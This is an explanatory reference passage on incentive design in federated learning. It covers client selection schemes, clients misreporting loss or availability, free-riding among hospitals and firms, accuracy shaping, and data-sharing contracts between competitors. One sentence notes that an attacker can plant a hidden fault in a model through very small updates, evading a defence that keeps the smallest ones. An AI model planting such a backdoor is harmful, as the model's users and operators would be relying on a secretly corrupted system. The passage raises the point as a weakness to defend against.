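Such a guarantee is practical with 100 clients, but 2 million places are too few to give each of 10 million phones even one round. A server could instead guarantee places to groups, such as phones of each speed class, or pay a small fee to every phone that is ready to train.

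### Lying to get selected

Clients can lie to improve their chances of being selected under any rule that uses information they provide. Shi and colleagues note that some systems simply trust what clients report about their data.

FedCS relies on devices to report their own resources. A slow phone could claim to be fast and be selected, though it would then miss the deadline. Oort avoids this by timing devices in earlier rounds, so a phone can make itself look slower than it is but not faster.

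Loss is easier to fake. If the fast phone reports a loss of 3.0 instead of 0.5, its score rises from 50 to 300. Oort limits the effect of false reports by capping unusually high scores, choosing partly at random among the top devices, and no longer favouring a device after about ten selections. But ten selections are 50 times the average in the project with 10 million phones, and a new account would reset the count.

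Lai and colleagues tested these defences by giving some devices wrongly labelled data, and Oort still beat random selection. Those devices reported their true loss, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if owners earned money by inflating it. Oort also lets devices add random noise to their reported loss for privacy, which would make a false report harder to recognise.

With REFL, a phone can falsely claim that it will soon be unavailable. Abdelmoniem and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on the waiting period to limit it. With a wait of five rounds, a phone that always lies could still take part in every sixth round, or about 333 times in 2,000 rounds. The server could compare each forecast with the phone's later availability, but only if it can recognise the phone when it returns.

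Some clients may cheat for reasons other than money. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a defence that keeps the smallest updates, on the assumption that attackers send large ones. An attacker can plant a hidden fault in the model through very small updates, and the server will then keep those over honest ones.

*Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes selecting connected cars by auction. Cars report their costs and the mix of data they hold, and the server favours those that fill gaps in the data used so far. The payment rule comes from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which pays each winner according to its effect on everyone else's benefit, so a car gains nothing by misreporting its costs. Each car also pays a deposit, which discourages it from leaving before it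 delivers its update. In simulations, the scheme needed 20% to 75% as many rounds as rival methods to reach the final target accuracy.

False claims about data are harder to prevent, because a car that claims to have scarce data looks more valuable. Tan and colleagues argue that a car can't know which data are scarce, since it doesn't know what data other cars hold or which cars the server chose before. That protection could weaken over time, as they also warn that under simpler schemes, clients can work out what a server is looking for by dealing with it repeatedly.

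### Choosing clients and buying privacy together

Clients may also differ in how much privacy they demand. *JSAM* (Joint client Selection and privacy compensAtion Mechanism; Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026) sets selection and payment together for such clients. In the paper's model, each client adds its own random noise to its updates. The server pays client $k$ to accept a privacy budget $\varepsilon_k$, where a larger budget means less noise and weaker privacy. The client's profit is its payment minus $c_k\varepsilon_k$, where $c_k$ is larger for clients that mind losing privacy more.

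A "privacy straggler" is a client that allows only a very small privacy budget. It may have a fast phone and good data, but its updates are so noisy that they damage the model. If the server selects all clients equally often, it must either accept the noise or pay that client a lot to reduce it.

Xu and colleagues describe the damage to the model with a formula based on a limit on the training error:

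$$D + \sqrt{D^2 + Q\sum_k \frac{p_k^2}{\varepsilon_k^2}}, \qquad D = \sum_k \left|p_k - \frac{1}{N}\right| .$$

Here $p_k$ is client $k$'s share of all selections, $N$ is the number of clients, and $Q$ is a constant that depends on the task. $D$ measures how far selection departs from equal shares. The sum measures the harm from noise and covers only clients with a share above zero.

In an example with ten clients and $Q = 1$, nine clients have a budget of 1 and the tenth has a budget of 0.1. With equal shares, $D$ is zero and the sum is 1.09, of which the tenth client contributes 1. The formula gives 1.04. If the server drops the tenth client and gives its share to one of the others, $D$ rises to 0.2 but the sum falls to 0.12. The formula then gives 0.60, so dropping the tenth client helps even though the model loses that client's data.

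In the best plan that Xu and colleagues derive, the least sensitive client gets at least an equal share of selections and most of the others get exactly an equal share. Clients above a certain sensitivity get none, except that one at the boundary may get a reduced share. The server then minimises the total payments plus the damage multiplied by the importance of accuracy.

The server doesn't know how sensitive each client is, so it has to give clients a reason to report their sensitivity truthfully. Suppose it buys a budget of 1 from every client that reports a sensitivity below 0.6, and nothing from the rest. JSAM's payment rule then pays each selected client 0.6. A client whose true sensitivity is 0.2 makes a profit of 0.4. It gains nothing by reporting 0.5 and loses the sale if it reports 0.7. In the full version, the server also buys less from clients that report a higher sensitivity.

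As with a menu of contracts, the server pays many clients more than the minimum they would have accepted. In the simulations, sensitivities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the server had to plan as if each client were twice as sensitive as it actually was.

Xu and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with ten selected per round for 1,000 rounds. JSAM selected more clients as spending grew, from 27 at a total cost of 1.32 to 41 at 3.45. The paper's abstract reports accuracy up to 15% higher than with equal selection, but its discussion of the results reports up to 8% over rival schemes, including equal selection.

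JSAM's gain disappeared when the budget was large. At a cost of about 590, with similar data on every client, it reached 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.5% for equal selection. A much simpler rule, which always used the 50 or 75 clients with the lowest privacy costs, beat equal selection by up to 12% on small and moderate budgets. JSAM probably benefits more from leaving out the most expensive clients than from its finer calculations.

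Selecting clients by loss generally did worse than the other methods because it ignored the cost of privacy. A server also could not easily combine JSAM with a rule like Oort's. The noise each client needs depends on how often it will take part, so the server has to fix the selection probabilities before training begins.

In JSAM's formula, dropping a client with rare data raises $D$ by as much as dropping one with common data. People with an unusual illness might be more protective of their records, and JSAM would then exclude them first, even though their data might matter more to a medical model. The simulations did not test this case because they drew each client's sensitivity at random.

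Privacy stragglers arise because each client sets its own level of noise. In Google's latest Gboard system, the training program instead adds noise to the combined result, so one cautious owner cannot make the whole model noisier. An owner who wants stronger protection must either accept the common guarantee or opt out.

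## What keeps institutions from free-riding on one another?

When every member of a consortium gets the finished model no matter how much it contributes, each has a reason to contribute too little, and usually no outside company will pay to make up the shortfall. Researchers have proposed that members pay each other, stop cooperating with anyone who holds back, or give low contributors a weaker model. When members' data differ, payments can also reflect how useful each member's data are to the others.

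### Paying a slow member to speed up

Tang and Wong study computing power. In their model, the slowest member determines how many rounds the group can finish before the deadline, so a member that pays for extra speed gains nothing unless the slowest one speeds up too.

Suppose hospitals A and B train a model together for $r$ hundred rounds. After its own training costs, A gains $14r - r^2$ and B gains $2r - r^2$, in thousands of dollars. A would prefer 700 rounds, but B has less use for the model and would prefer 100. Since B won't train past 100 rounds, A gains at most \$13,000 and B gains at most \$1,000. Their combined gain would be largest at 400 rounds, but B would lose \$8,000 there, so A would have to pay B to keep training.

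In Tang and Wong's scheme, each member sends the server two numbers: how many rounds it wants and a price per round. The server averages the requested numbers of rounds and tells each member how much computing power it needs to meet the deadline. It then arranges the members in a circle and calculates the payment to member $n$ as

$$m_n = r\,(\pi_{n+1} - \pi_{n+2}),$$

where $\pi_{n+1}$ and $\pi_{n+2}$ are the prices named by the next two members. A negative result means that the member pays. A member's own price does not affect its own payment, so it cannot earn more by naming a higher one. Each price appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the payments sum to zero.

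The formula needs at least three members. With two, Tang and Wong add a virtual third member that has no costs and gains nothing from the model. The following messages are an equilibrium for A and B:

| Member | Rounds requested | Price per 100 rounds | Payment received per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | \$0 | −\$6,000 |
| B | 400 | \$0 | \$6,000 |
| Virtual member | 400 | \$6,000 | \$0 |

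A pays B \$24,000 for the 400 rounds. With the payment included, each hospital gains $8r - r^2$ thousand dollars from $r$ hundred rounds. This gain is largest at 400 rounds, where each hospital ends up with \$16,000, so neither wants to change its request.

Tang and Wong prove that every equilibrium of their scheme maximises the members' total gain. At the chosen number of rounds, no member would gain from slightly more or fewer. The payments cancel out when all the members' gains are added up, so the group would not gain from a change either.

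The equilibrium analysis assumes that members know each other's costs and benefits. Without this knowledge, they can exchange messages repeatedly before training. If one member requests more training rounds than its neighbour, a price changes so that the member receives less per round and the neighbour receives more. Tang and Wong prove that the process converges if everyone follows the procedure, but a member might still gain by sending misleading requests.

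In one set of simulations, ten organisations trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. When five of them valued accuracy four times as much as the others did, those five paid the rest, but no organisation paid another when all ten valued accuracy equally.

### A member can still lose from the payments

The scheme satisfies individual rationality only when compared with not training at all. A member may do better by, for example, training alone or cooperating without payments.

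Suppose A now gains $6r - r^2$, so it would prefer 300 rounds, while B is unchanged. Without payments, they run 100 rounds and A gains \$5,000. Under the scheme, they run 200 rounds and A pays B \$4,000, which leaves A with \$4,000. The scheme raises the total gain from \$6,000 to \$8,000, but A would rather not have it because it ends up \$1,000 worse off.

A loses because it also pays for the first 100 rounds, which B would have run for free. If A paid only for the second 100, it would end up with \$6,000 and B with \$2,000, so both would gain. But they would first have to agree on how many rounds B would have run without payment, and B would have a reason to claim it would have run none.

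### Replacing the trusted server

Competitors may not trust anyone to collect their messages and money. *A Blockchain-Empowered Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Tang, Peng and Wong, 2024) uses a smart contract for this, a program that runs on a blockchain without a central operator.

A blockchain charges for every calculation and payment, so the contract uses only simple operations. A separate procedure combines the members' debts so that members make at most twice the minimum number of payments. In a demonstration on Ethereum, a public blockchain platform, the negotiation took tens of minutes, while training may take one to ten days.

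Tang and colleagues point out that a member can free-ride during the negotiation or by breaking the agreement later. They prove that members who have made an agreement about computing power prefer to keep it, but this proof does not rule out cheating on data. A blockchain can record that a hospital's update arrived on time, but not whether the hospital trained on real patient records.

### Refusing to cooperate next time

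Institutions often retrain a model as they collect new data, so a member that free-rides today may need its partners again next month. In *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021) study an endless series of training projects in which each client decides how many of its records to use.

In one model of a single project, each client has a target for the total amount of data the group uses, which is higher for clients that value accuracy more or have lower computing costs. Each client adds records until the group's total reaches that client's target or the client runs out of records. Suppose five clients have 10,000 records each and targets of 40,000, 30,000, 23,000, 15,000 and 8,000. The two with the highest targets use all their records, the client with a target of 23,000 uses 3,000, and the other two free-ride.

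Over many projects, the clients can agree to use more data and threaten to return to the single-project equilibrium forever if anyone breaks the agreement. The threat works if clients care enough about the future. The discount factor $\delta$ is the value today of one dollar's benefit from the next project. Cheating does not pay if

$$\delta \ge \frac{u_{\text{cheat}} - u_{\text{coop}}}{u_{\text{cheat}} - u_{\text{punish}}},$$

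where the three terms are a client's gains per project from cheating while the others cooperate, from cooperating, and from the punishment.

In the example of three hospitals from the start of this reference, each gains 6 when all three contribute, but a hospital that holds back gains 8. Once cooperation ends, only one hospital contributes and gains 1, while the other two gain 5 each. A hospital that expects to gain 5 will cooperate only if $\delta$ is at least (8 − 6)/(8 − 5), or 2/3. If it expects to be the one that contributes, 2/7 is enough.

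The discount factor also reflects the chance that there will be a next project. If that chance is only 60%, $\delta$ cannot exceed 0.6, and even a very patient hospital may cheat.

In simulations by Zhang and colleagues with 100 clients, those that joined the cooperation used all their data once the discount factor $\delta$ reached 0.87. Banks that retrain every month could meet this threshold easily, because they would only need to value a benefit a year away a fifth as much as one today. A consortium with one project a year would miss it if there were a 15% chance of breaking up before the next project.

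The threat reduced the number of free-riders from 137 to 1 in a group of 200 clients and increased the data used by 82% in a group of 181. But each simulated client drew 10,000 images from a set of only 60,000, and the formula counts every copy as new data, so these results are weak evidence of how much a real model's accuracy would improve.

### Mistakes, forgiveness and phones

The other members also have to know who broke the agreement. Zhang and colleagues assume that clients report honestly and that the server can verify their contributions, for example with trusted execution environments.

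Permanent punishment is risky if members make honest mistakes. If each of ten hospitals has a 1% chance per project of accidentally delivering too little, there is about a 10% chance that cooperation will end in any given project. With 1,000 clients and the same error rate, it would almost certainly end in the first project.

Punishment also hurts the hospitals that impose it. In the three-hospital example, it reduces the total gain from 18 to 11, so they would be tempted to forgive a hospital that cheats. The threat of punishment does little to deter a hospital that expects to be forgiven.

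Excluding only the hospital that cheated, and only from the next project, might work better. That hospital would then train alone and gain 1 instead of 6. Losing 5 in the next project offsets the 2 it gained by cheating if $\delta$ is at least 0.4. The hospitals need a contract that lets them exclude a member and withhold the new model from it.

The threat of losing future cooperation doesn't deter the owners of anonymous phones, which may take part only once. The server could punish free-riding only by making the model worse for everyone, including the owners who cooperated.

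### Giving low contributors a weaker model

Karimireddy and colleagues propose accuracy shaping, in which the quality of the model a client receives depends on how much data it contributed. The server can weaken a model by training it on less data or adding noise. The full model is then no longer a public good, because the server can keep it from clients that contribute too little.

Let $a(m)$ be the accuracy of a model trained on $m$ samples and $m^*$ the number of samples a client would collect if it trained alone. A client that contributes $m$ samples receives a model with accuracy

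$$
\begin{cases}
a(m) & \text{if } m \le m^*,\\
a(m^*) + (c+\epsilon)(m-m^*) & \text{if } m^* < m < m^{\max},\\
a(\text{all clients' samples}) & \text{if } m \ge m^{\max}.
\end{cases}
$$

Here $c$ is the client's cost per sample, measured in units of accuracy, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny bonus. Up to $m^*$, the client receives a model no more accurate than it could train alone. Each further sample improves that model by slightly more than $c$, so the client keeps contributing until it reaches $m^{\max}$ and receives the full model. In equilibrium, every client does this and the server never has to weaken a model.

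The earlier example of under-contribution shows who benefits from accuracy shaping. Each of the ten clients pays \$1 per sample and values a one-percentage-point drop in error at \$2,000, so accuracy shaping lowers a client's error by one percentage point for every 2,000 samples it collects beyond what it would collect alone. The table compares the results, assuming the clients share the work equally.

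| | Training alone | Everyone gets the full model | Accuracy shaping | Largest total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per client | 10,000 | 1,000 | about 26,100 | about 4,640 |
| Error | 10% | 10% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Gain per client compared with training alone | – | \$9,000 | about \$0 | about \$16,100 |

Accuracy shaping produces by far the best model, but the cost of collecting more data cancels out everything the clients gain from it. They would be better off with free-riding, which would save them most of what it costs to train on their own. Karimireddy and colleagues aimed to maximize data collection, and they note that the benefit goes to the model's end users. The rule would therefore suit a regulator that wants safer cars or better diagnoses, but hospitals negotiating for themselves would have little reason to choose it.

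### What a weaker model costs

Some institutions cannot collect more data. In the same example, a hospital with only 12,000 records would receive a model with 9% error, although a model with about 2% error already exists. Giving it the better model would cost almost nothing and be worth about \$14,000 to the hospital, and its patients would benefit too. But if the server made exceptions, other hospitals would have a reason to claim they had no more records.

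The server also has to know each client's cost per sample. A client that exaggerated its cost could get a larger improvement for each sample it contributed. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a version for unknown costs, in which the server has to give up some of its advantage to give clients a reason to report their costs honestly.

Accuracy shaping has another problem in federated learning. The analysis behind it assumes that clients send their samples to the server, which then decides what model to return. In ordinary federated averaging, every client receives the current shared model in each round, so it could keep a good copy from late in training. To prevent this, the server would have to send weaker models throughout training, which might also make the clients' updates less useful. Tang and colleagues treat the model as a public good because clients receive it during training.

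Accuracy shaping can help with tasks that are too expensive for any client to attempt alone, because enough clients can cover the cost together. But contributing nothing remains an equilibrium, since a client that contributed alone would get nothing useful in return. The server could avoid this outcome by committing to add some data of its own.

RealFM, a mechanism proposed in 2023, extends accuracy shaping to devices without requiring them to share their data. It also allows a model's value to rise at a varying rate as its accuracy improves.

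For a keyboard app, the server would still have to know what each phone contributed and send different models to different owners. With the learning curve that Karimireddy and colleagues use, the original rule would also require a client in a very large group to supply about three times as much data as it would collect alone, and a phone's owner is unlikely to type that much more.

### Paying for data that help others

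So far, one client's record has been as useful as another's. Alkarmi and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, the benefit to client $i$ is

$$a_i = 1 - \Big(1 + \sum_j w_{ij}s_j\Big)^{-\beta},$$

where $s_j$ is the amount of data client $j$ contributes, $w_{ij}$ is how useful that data is to client $i$, and $\beta$ controls how quickly more data helps.

One approach adapts a payment rule from economics called the externality mechanism. An externality is an effect of one party's choice on others, such as the benefit that one hospital's records bring to the rest. The rule reimburses each client for the cost of its data, then charges it for all the useful data in the project, including its own. The price per unit is the value the client places on one more unit.

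Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, contribute 2,000 records each, and a perfect model would be worth \$1 million to each of them. A's records are unusually informative, so B and C find them three times as useful as their own. Records from B or C are half as useful to another hospital as its own. Contributing costs A \$100 per record and the others \$35. With $\beta = 1$ and data measured in thousands of records, the total gain is largest when each hospital contributes 2,000 records.

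| | A | B and C, each |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the model | \$800,000 | \$900,000 |
| Cost of contributing | \$200,000 | \$70,000 |
| Charge for useful data | \$160,000 | \$90,000 |
| Payment received | \$40,000 | −\$20,000 |
| Net gain | \$640,000 | \$810,000 |
| Net gain from training alone | \$468,000 | \$661,000 |

B and C each pay \$20,000, and A receives \$40,000. The payments sum to zero, and every hospital does better than it would alone. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that this holds more generally as long as no client's data make another's model worse and no client is already supplying all the data it can.

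### Fair payments can lead to too much data

The externality mechanism does not pay clients in proportion to what they add. Alkarmi and colleagues compare it with a rule that gives each client a total benefit equal to its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which clients could join. For the contributions in the table, the Shapley rule would pay A about \$420,000, more than ten times what the externality mechanism pays it. B and C would each pay about \$210,000 and keep \$620,000, less than they could gain alone.

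An institution whose records do most to improve the others' models could reasonably argue that it deserves a larger payment. But Alkarmi and colleagues prove that payments based on the Shapley value generally lead some institutions to contribute too much. The Shapley value includes what an institution would add to a small group, where extra data matters more than in the full group, so it rewards institutions for data that the full group hardly needs.

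The externality mechanism avoids this waste but can be less fair. In one of the researchers' calculations with three clients, one received 80% of its Shapley value and another 139%. When clients had the same costs and equally useful data, both rules were fair by this measure.

In another experiment, three clients with 400 images each trained a digit-recognition model. When the cost of contributing data was low, all three had reason to take part under either rule. At ten times that cost, some would have left under the Shapley rule, and the total gain was higher under the externality mechanism.

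If a client's data does others more harm than good, the externality mechanism charges the client for the harm, and the client is better off training alone. This could happen to a hospital that labels its scans differently from everyone else. Under the Shapley rule, the client's decision to stay also depends on how much the others' data helps or harms it, so a mildly harmful client may stay.

The externality mechanism would be hard to use. Each client has to propose a contribution and a price for every client, so a group of ten would exchange 200 numbers each time. The researchers have not yet found a way for clients to reach the equilibrium. They calculated it by maximising the total gain directly, which requires all the private information that the clients' messages are supposed to replace.

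### Dividing the profits

Institutions that sell a model or services based on it can use the income to reward contributors. In *Incentivizing Data Contribution in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2022), each client chooses how many records to use, knowing that more records also mean a higher privacy cost. The researchers compare four ways of dividing the profit:

- equal shares;
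- shares in proportion to the number of correctly labelled records;
- leave-one-out shares, based on how much accuracy would fall without the client;
- shares based on the Shapley value.

When clients split the profit equally, a client with good data has no special reason to contribute more, because the other clients receive most of the extra profit from any records it adds.

Leave-one-out shares favour large contributors more than proportional shares do. Suppose three clients contribute 10,000, 10,000 and 1,000 records, and the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the total, as in the example of under-contribution. The small client gets 4.8% of the profit under proportional shares but only 3.1% under leave-one-out, because its records add little to what the others already supplied.

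The researchers calculated the results for five clients with 10,000 photographs each, using an accuracy curve fitted to real training runs. Leave-one-out generally led to the most data and the best model, but fewer clients contributed. When all five had equally good data, three contributed nothing.

That may be acceptable when everyone's photographs come from the same collection, as they did here. If the three clients were hospitals with different patients, the model would learn nothing from those patients, and its test accuracy might not reveal the problem.

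The researchers assume that the server knows how many records each client uses. But a client could copy its records to increase its share when shares are proportional to record count. The researchers expect leave-one-out and Shapley shares to discourage this, since copies add little accuracy, but they did not test it.

### Letting clients reduce their contributions

In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026) propose a method that uses neither payments nor penalties. In each round, every client updates the model as usual and also adjusts how much data it uses, adding more if the benefit to itself outweighs the burden and using less if it does not. The server then adjusts the clients' weights in the average. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, training succeeds while the amounts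 of data settle at a Nash equilibrium.

This makes free-riding predictable but does not prevent it. In one digit-recognition test, three of five clients used all their data and the other two used none, so the group used 46,000 of the 60,000 available samples. Each client's benefit and cost per sample were constant in this test, so contributing either everything or nothing made sense.

Another version of the method, for games with several equilibria, is supposed to pick the best one for the group. For the test, Maleki and colleagues chose a formula that they describe as rewarding more data. But the formula's value rises with the total amount of data, and the method minimises it, so the method would favour less data. With constant benefits and costs, there would normally be only one equilibrium to choose from anyway.

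### What each remedy needs

The table leaves out Maleki and colleagues' method, because it adapts to free-riding instead of discouraging it.

| Remedy | Needs money? | Needs to identify members? | Needs a trusted server? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for training speed (Tang and Wong) | Yes, between members | Yes, until they settle their payments | Yes, or a blockchain | Simulation with ten organisations and handwritten digits, and later a demonstration on Ethereum |
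| Ending cooperation (Zhang and colleagues) | No | Yes, across projects | Yes, to verify contributions | Simulations with up to 200 clients and handwritten digits |
| Accuracy shaping (Karimireddy and colleagues) | No | Yes, during the project | Yes, to withhold the full model | Calculated equilibria, without training a model |
| Externality payments (Alkarmi and colleagues) | Yes, between members | Yes, until they settle their payments | Yes, to handle messages and payments | Calculations, and training with three clients on handwritten digits |
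| Profit shares (Huang and colleagues) | Yes, from selling the model or services | Yes, until they divide the profits | Yes, to measure contributions | Calculations for five clients, based on training with small photographs |

In these tests, the researchers chose the costs and benefits and then calculated what a self-interested client would do, so no institution had to decide whether to risk its own money or data.

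All five remedies also depend on honest contributions. A hospital could meet its deadline by training on 1,000 records and claiming 10,000. A contract among ten known members could let an auditor inspect each one's records. At \$20,000 per audit, this would cost \$200,000, which may be worthwhile for a valuable model. Auditing a million phones at even \$1 each would cost five times as much.

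## Which institutions agree to train together, and on what terms?

Payments, threats and weaker models apply once a group has formed. Each institution must first decide whether to join and with whom. It may lose by joining if the shared model fits its data less well than a model it trains alone, or if the shared model works well for everyone but helps a competitor most.

### When a large hospital does better alone

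Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, study how institutions sort themselves into groups. Each group averages its members' models, weighted by how much data each member has, and every institution wants the lowest expected error on its own data. Take hospitals that each estimate how long their patients need to recover from an operation. The expected squared error of hospital $j$ is

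$$\text{error}_j = \frac{\mu}{N} + \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} n_i^2 + (N-n_j)^2}{N^2}\,\sigma^2,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of records at hospital $i$ and $N$ is the group's total. Patients within one hospital vary by $\mu$, and the hospitals' true averages vary by $\sigma^2$. The first term shrinks as the group gains records. The second is the error from mixing in patients who recover differently, and it is zero for a hospital on its own.

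In one of their examples, $\mu$ is 10 and $\sigma^2$ is 1. Hospitals A and B have 5 records each, and C has 25.

| Groups | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| A with B, C alone | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| B with C, A alone | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

C would like exactly one small partner, but neither A nor B will agree, because each does better with the other. If all three train together, C wants to leave. A and B also want C to leave, because its 25 records dominate the average and pull it towards C's patients. The only stable arrangement, where no set of hospitals could all do better by regrouping, is for A and B to train together and C to train alone.

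Payments would not change this. The three hospitals' errors add up to 3.4 when C stays out and 3.5 when it joins. If the hospitals value a unit of error equally, the full group creates no gain that anyone could use to pay C.

Training together reduces error for hospitals of equal size only if each has fewer than $\mu/\sigma^2$ records, which is 10 here. The same comparison between noise and difference appears in Li and colleagues' error formula. Three hospitals with 5 records each cut their error from 2.0 to 1.3 by training together, but three with 25 records each would double theirs from 0.4 to 0.8.

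### Letting each hospital adapt the result

Donahue and Kleinberg also let each member mix the shared model with its own, in whatever proportion suits it best. In a more flexible version, each member sees all the other members' models and chooses a separate weight for each. The table shows the errors when the members are three hospitals with 30 records each and a fourth with 300.

| Arrangement | Error of each small hospital | Error of the large hospital |
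|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.333 | 0.0333 |
| Small hospitals together, large one alone | 0.278 | 0.0333 |
| All together, each mixing the shared model with its own | 0.280 | 0.0326 |
| All together, with a separate weight for every model | 0.269 | 0.0325 |

With simple mixing, no hospital gains by leaving on its own, but the three small ones would do slightly better if they left as a group. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that when members come in two sizes, this method always has a stable arrangement: either everyone trains together, or the small members form one group and the large members another.

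Separate weights remove the conflict because a member can give an unhelpful model a weight near zero. But somebody has to handle each hospital's model individually, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent and rivals may not accept.

Even in the best case, the large hospital reduces its error by only 2%, while the small ones reduce theirs by 19%. A few weeks of lawyers' time could cost the large hospital more than its 2% improvement is worth. The formula omits such costs, and Donahue and Kleinberg derive it only for estimating averages and for linear regression. It also describes the average hospital of a given size, so one with very unusual patients could do much worse in the group and may not know its patients are unusual until it has joined.

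### Adjusting the weights so that members stay

Instead of changing who is in the group, the server can change how much each member's model counts. Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, propose a method of this kind called FedUCA. It involves no money. In each round:

1. The server sends every client the shared model and the weight that the client's own update had in it.
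2. The client subtracts its own update, mixes it back in at different weights, and tests each mixture on data it has set aside.
3. It sends the server a simple curve, described by three numbers, that shows how its accuracy depends on its weight. It also states the minimum accuracy it will accept.
4. The server looks for weights that meet these minimums, or come as close as possible.

If a client finds that the shared model is no better than its own, it rejects the shared model, continues alone and sends no update. In the meantime, the server keeps using that client's previous update.

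The server builds in a safety margin by planning with several sets of weights and then giving each client the average. Suppose a client's accuracy would be 70% at a weight of 0.1, 73% at 0.2 and 74% at 0.3. If the server splits its plan evenly between 0.1 and 0.3, the planned accuracy is 72%, but the client gets a weight of 0.2 and an accuracy of 73%. Averaging cannot satisfy a group whose demands conflict, because each client still ends up with one weight, which the server could have chosen directly.

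The researchers tested FedUCA on standard image sets, with data that differed between clients. Under ordinary federated averaging, the first shared model was worse than many clients' own models, so they rejected it. The next one was worse still because it had fewer updates. Participation was below 12%, compared with 51% to 54% under FedUCA. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, FedUCA's model was right 67% of the time, against 17% for federated averaging. A fairer comparison is with federated averaging after five rounds of compulsory participation, which reached 48%.

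The method aims to keep every client better off than it would be alone, but clients still turned the model down almost half the time. Planning with five sets of weights instead of one raised participation on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 53%, but accuracy rose only from 63.8% to 66.9%. Yashwanth and colleagues assume that clients report honestly, although a hospital could overstate its minimum to get a model that suits it better. They also assume that clients care only about their own accuracy, whereas a bank would also want to know how much the model helps a competing bank.

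### When a better model helps a rival

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, use the example of taxi companies that schedule their drivers with a model trained on past trips. A company with $n$ records has a cost per kilometre of

$$c(n) = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}},$$

where $a$ is the cost with a perfect model, $b$ is the part that better scheduling can save, and $\beta$ is smaller for harder learning tasks. A number $\gamma$ describes how similar the two services are. At 0 they do not compete, and close to 1 passengers hardly care which one they take.

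If the companies compete by deciding how many kilometres to offer, a company with $n_1$ records gains from pooling data with a rival that has $n_2$ when

$$(2-\gamma)\,\big[c(n_1) - c(n_1+n_2)\big] > \gamma\,\big[c(n_2) - c(n_1)\big].$$

The left side reflects what the company itself saves, and the right side reflects the cost advantage it gives up. A company with less data than its rival has no advantage to lose, so it always gains.

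Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.5 and that each company's cost is 40 cents per kilometre plus 10 cents divided by its millions of recorded trips. With demand as in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, and a market in which nobody would pay more than \$1 per kilometre, the profits could look like this:

| | 8 million and 2 million trips | 6 million and 4 million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Larger company, separate data | \$57.6 million | \$55.0 million |
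| Smaller company, separate data | \$46.2 million | \$52.4 million |
| Each company, pooled data | \$55.7 million | \$55.7 million |

In the first case, pooling saves the larger company a quarter of a cent per kilometre and the smaller one 4 cents. The larger company would still lose \$1.9 million, so it refuses, although its rival would gain \$9.5 million. In the second case, both companies gain.

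The rival must therefore bring enough data. For $\beta = 1$, the condition gives these minimum shares of the combined data:

| Similarity of the services ($\gamma$) | Companies compete on quantity | Companies compete on price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 39% | 43% |
| Close to 1 | 41% | 50% |

Price competition is harsher, because a company with lower costs can undercut the other. When companies compete on price and their services are almost identical, only rivals with nearly equal amounts of data will pool it. Harder tasks make cooperation more likely, but only slightly in this example. With $\beta = 0.5$, the 33% in the table becomes 31%.

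Tsoy and Konstantinov also simulated three and four companies that propose training groups to one another. The groups were smaller when the companies' products were more alike or the learning task was easier. All of these results assume that the companies have the same kind of data and that training costs nothing. So a company could refuse to train with others for purely commercial reasons, even if federated learning protected its data perfectly.

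### Sharing part of the data

Companies can also agree to share unequal amounts of data. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, when two companies bargain without paying each other, the smaller one shares all its data and the larger one shares only part. If the larger company has records of 8 million trips and the smaller has 2 million, the larger would share about 3% of its records. Its profit would rise by \$0.3 million, and the smaller company's would rise by \$1.1 million.

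The companies would do far better with full pooling and a payment between them. Full pooling raises their combined profit by \$7.6 million, and both would gain if the smaller company paid the larger a fixed fee between \$1.9 million and \$9.5 million.

In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) propose a contract that involves neither bargaining nor fees. They assume that companies attract customers by having more accurate models, and that accuracy also determines how many of those customers buy. The contract gives the company with the most data all the others' data. Each of the others gets just enough data to improve its accuracy by the same percentage.

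Suppose one travel site recommends a hotel the customer wants 60% of the time, another does so 40% of the time, and training on all their data together would raise the rate to 72%. The larger site gets all the data and reaches 72%, while the smaller one gets enough to reach 48%. Both rates have improved by a fifth, so neither site takes customers from the other, and both sell a fifth more.

The researchers prove that no company gains by hiding some of its data if each extra record helps less than the one before. They then divided 20,000 real hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia among two to ten imaginary companies. Expected profits rose by 8% to 68%, and the gain was smallest when there were two very unequal companies and the prediction task was easy. The learning curves did not quite meet the proof's condition, but a single company could still gain no more than 0.04% by hiding data.

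This contract requires companies to send their records to a trusted party, which federated learning is supposed to avoid. Like accuracy shaping, a federated version would have to give smaller members a weaker model, but here the purpose would be to protect the largest member's lead. That may be acceptable between travel sites, but among hospitals it would mean withholding a better diagnostic model from the smaller hospitals' patients.

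### Sharing the revenue

Rivals can also share what they earn from the model. In *Duopoly Business Competition in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Huang, Ke and Liu (2023) analyse two companies that choose how much data to contribute, then set prices for services based on the model, and finally compete for customers. They mention WeBank, a Chinese digital bank, and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which work together on federated learning and might compete for Chinese customers who need reinsurance.

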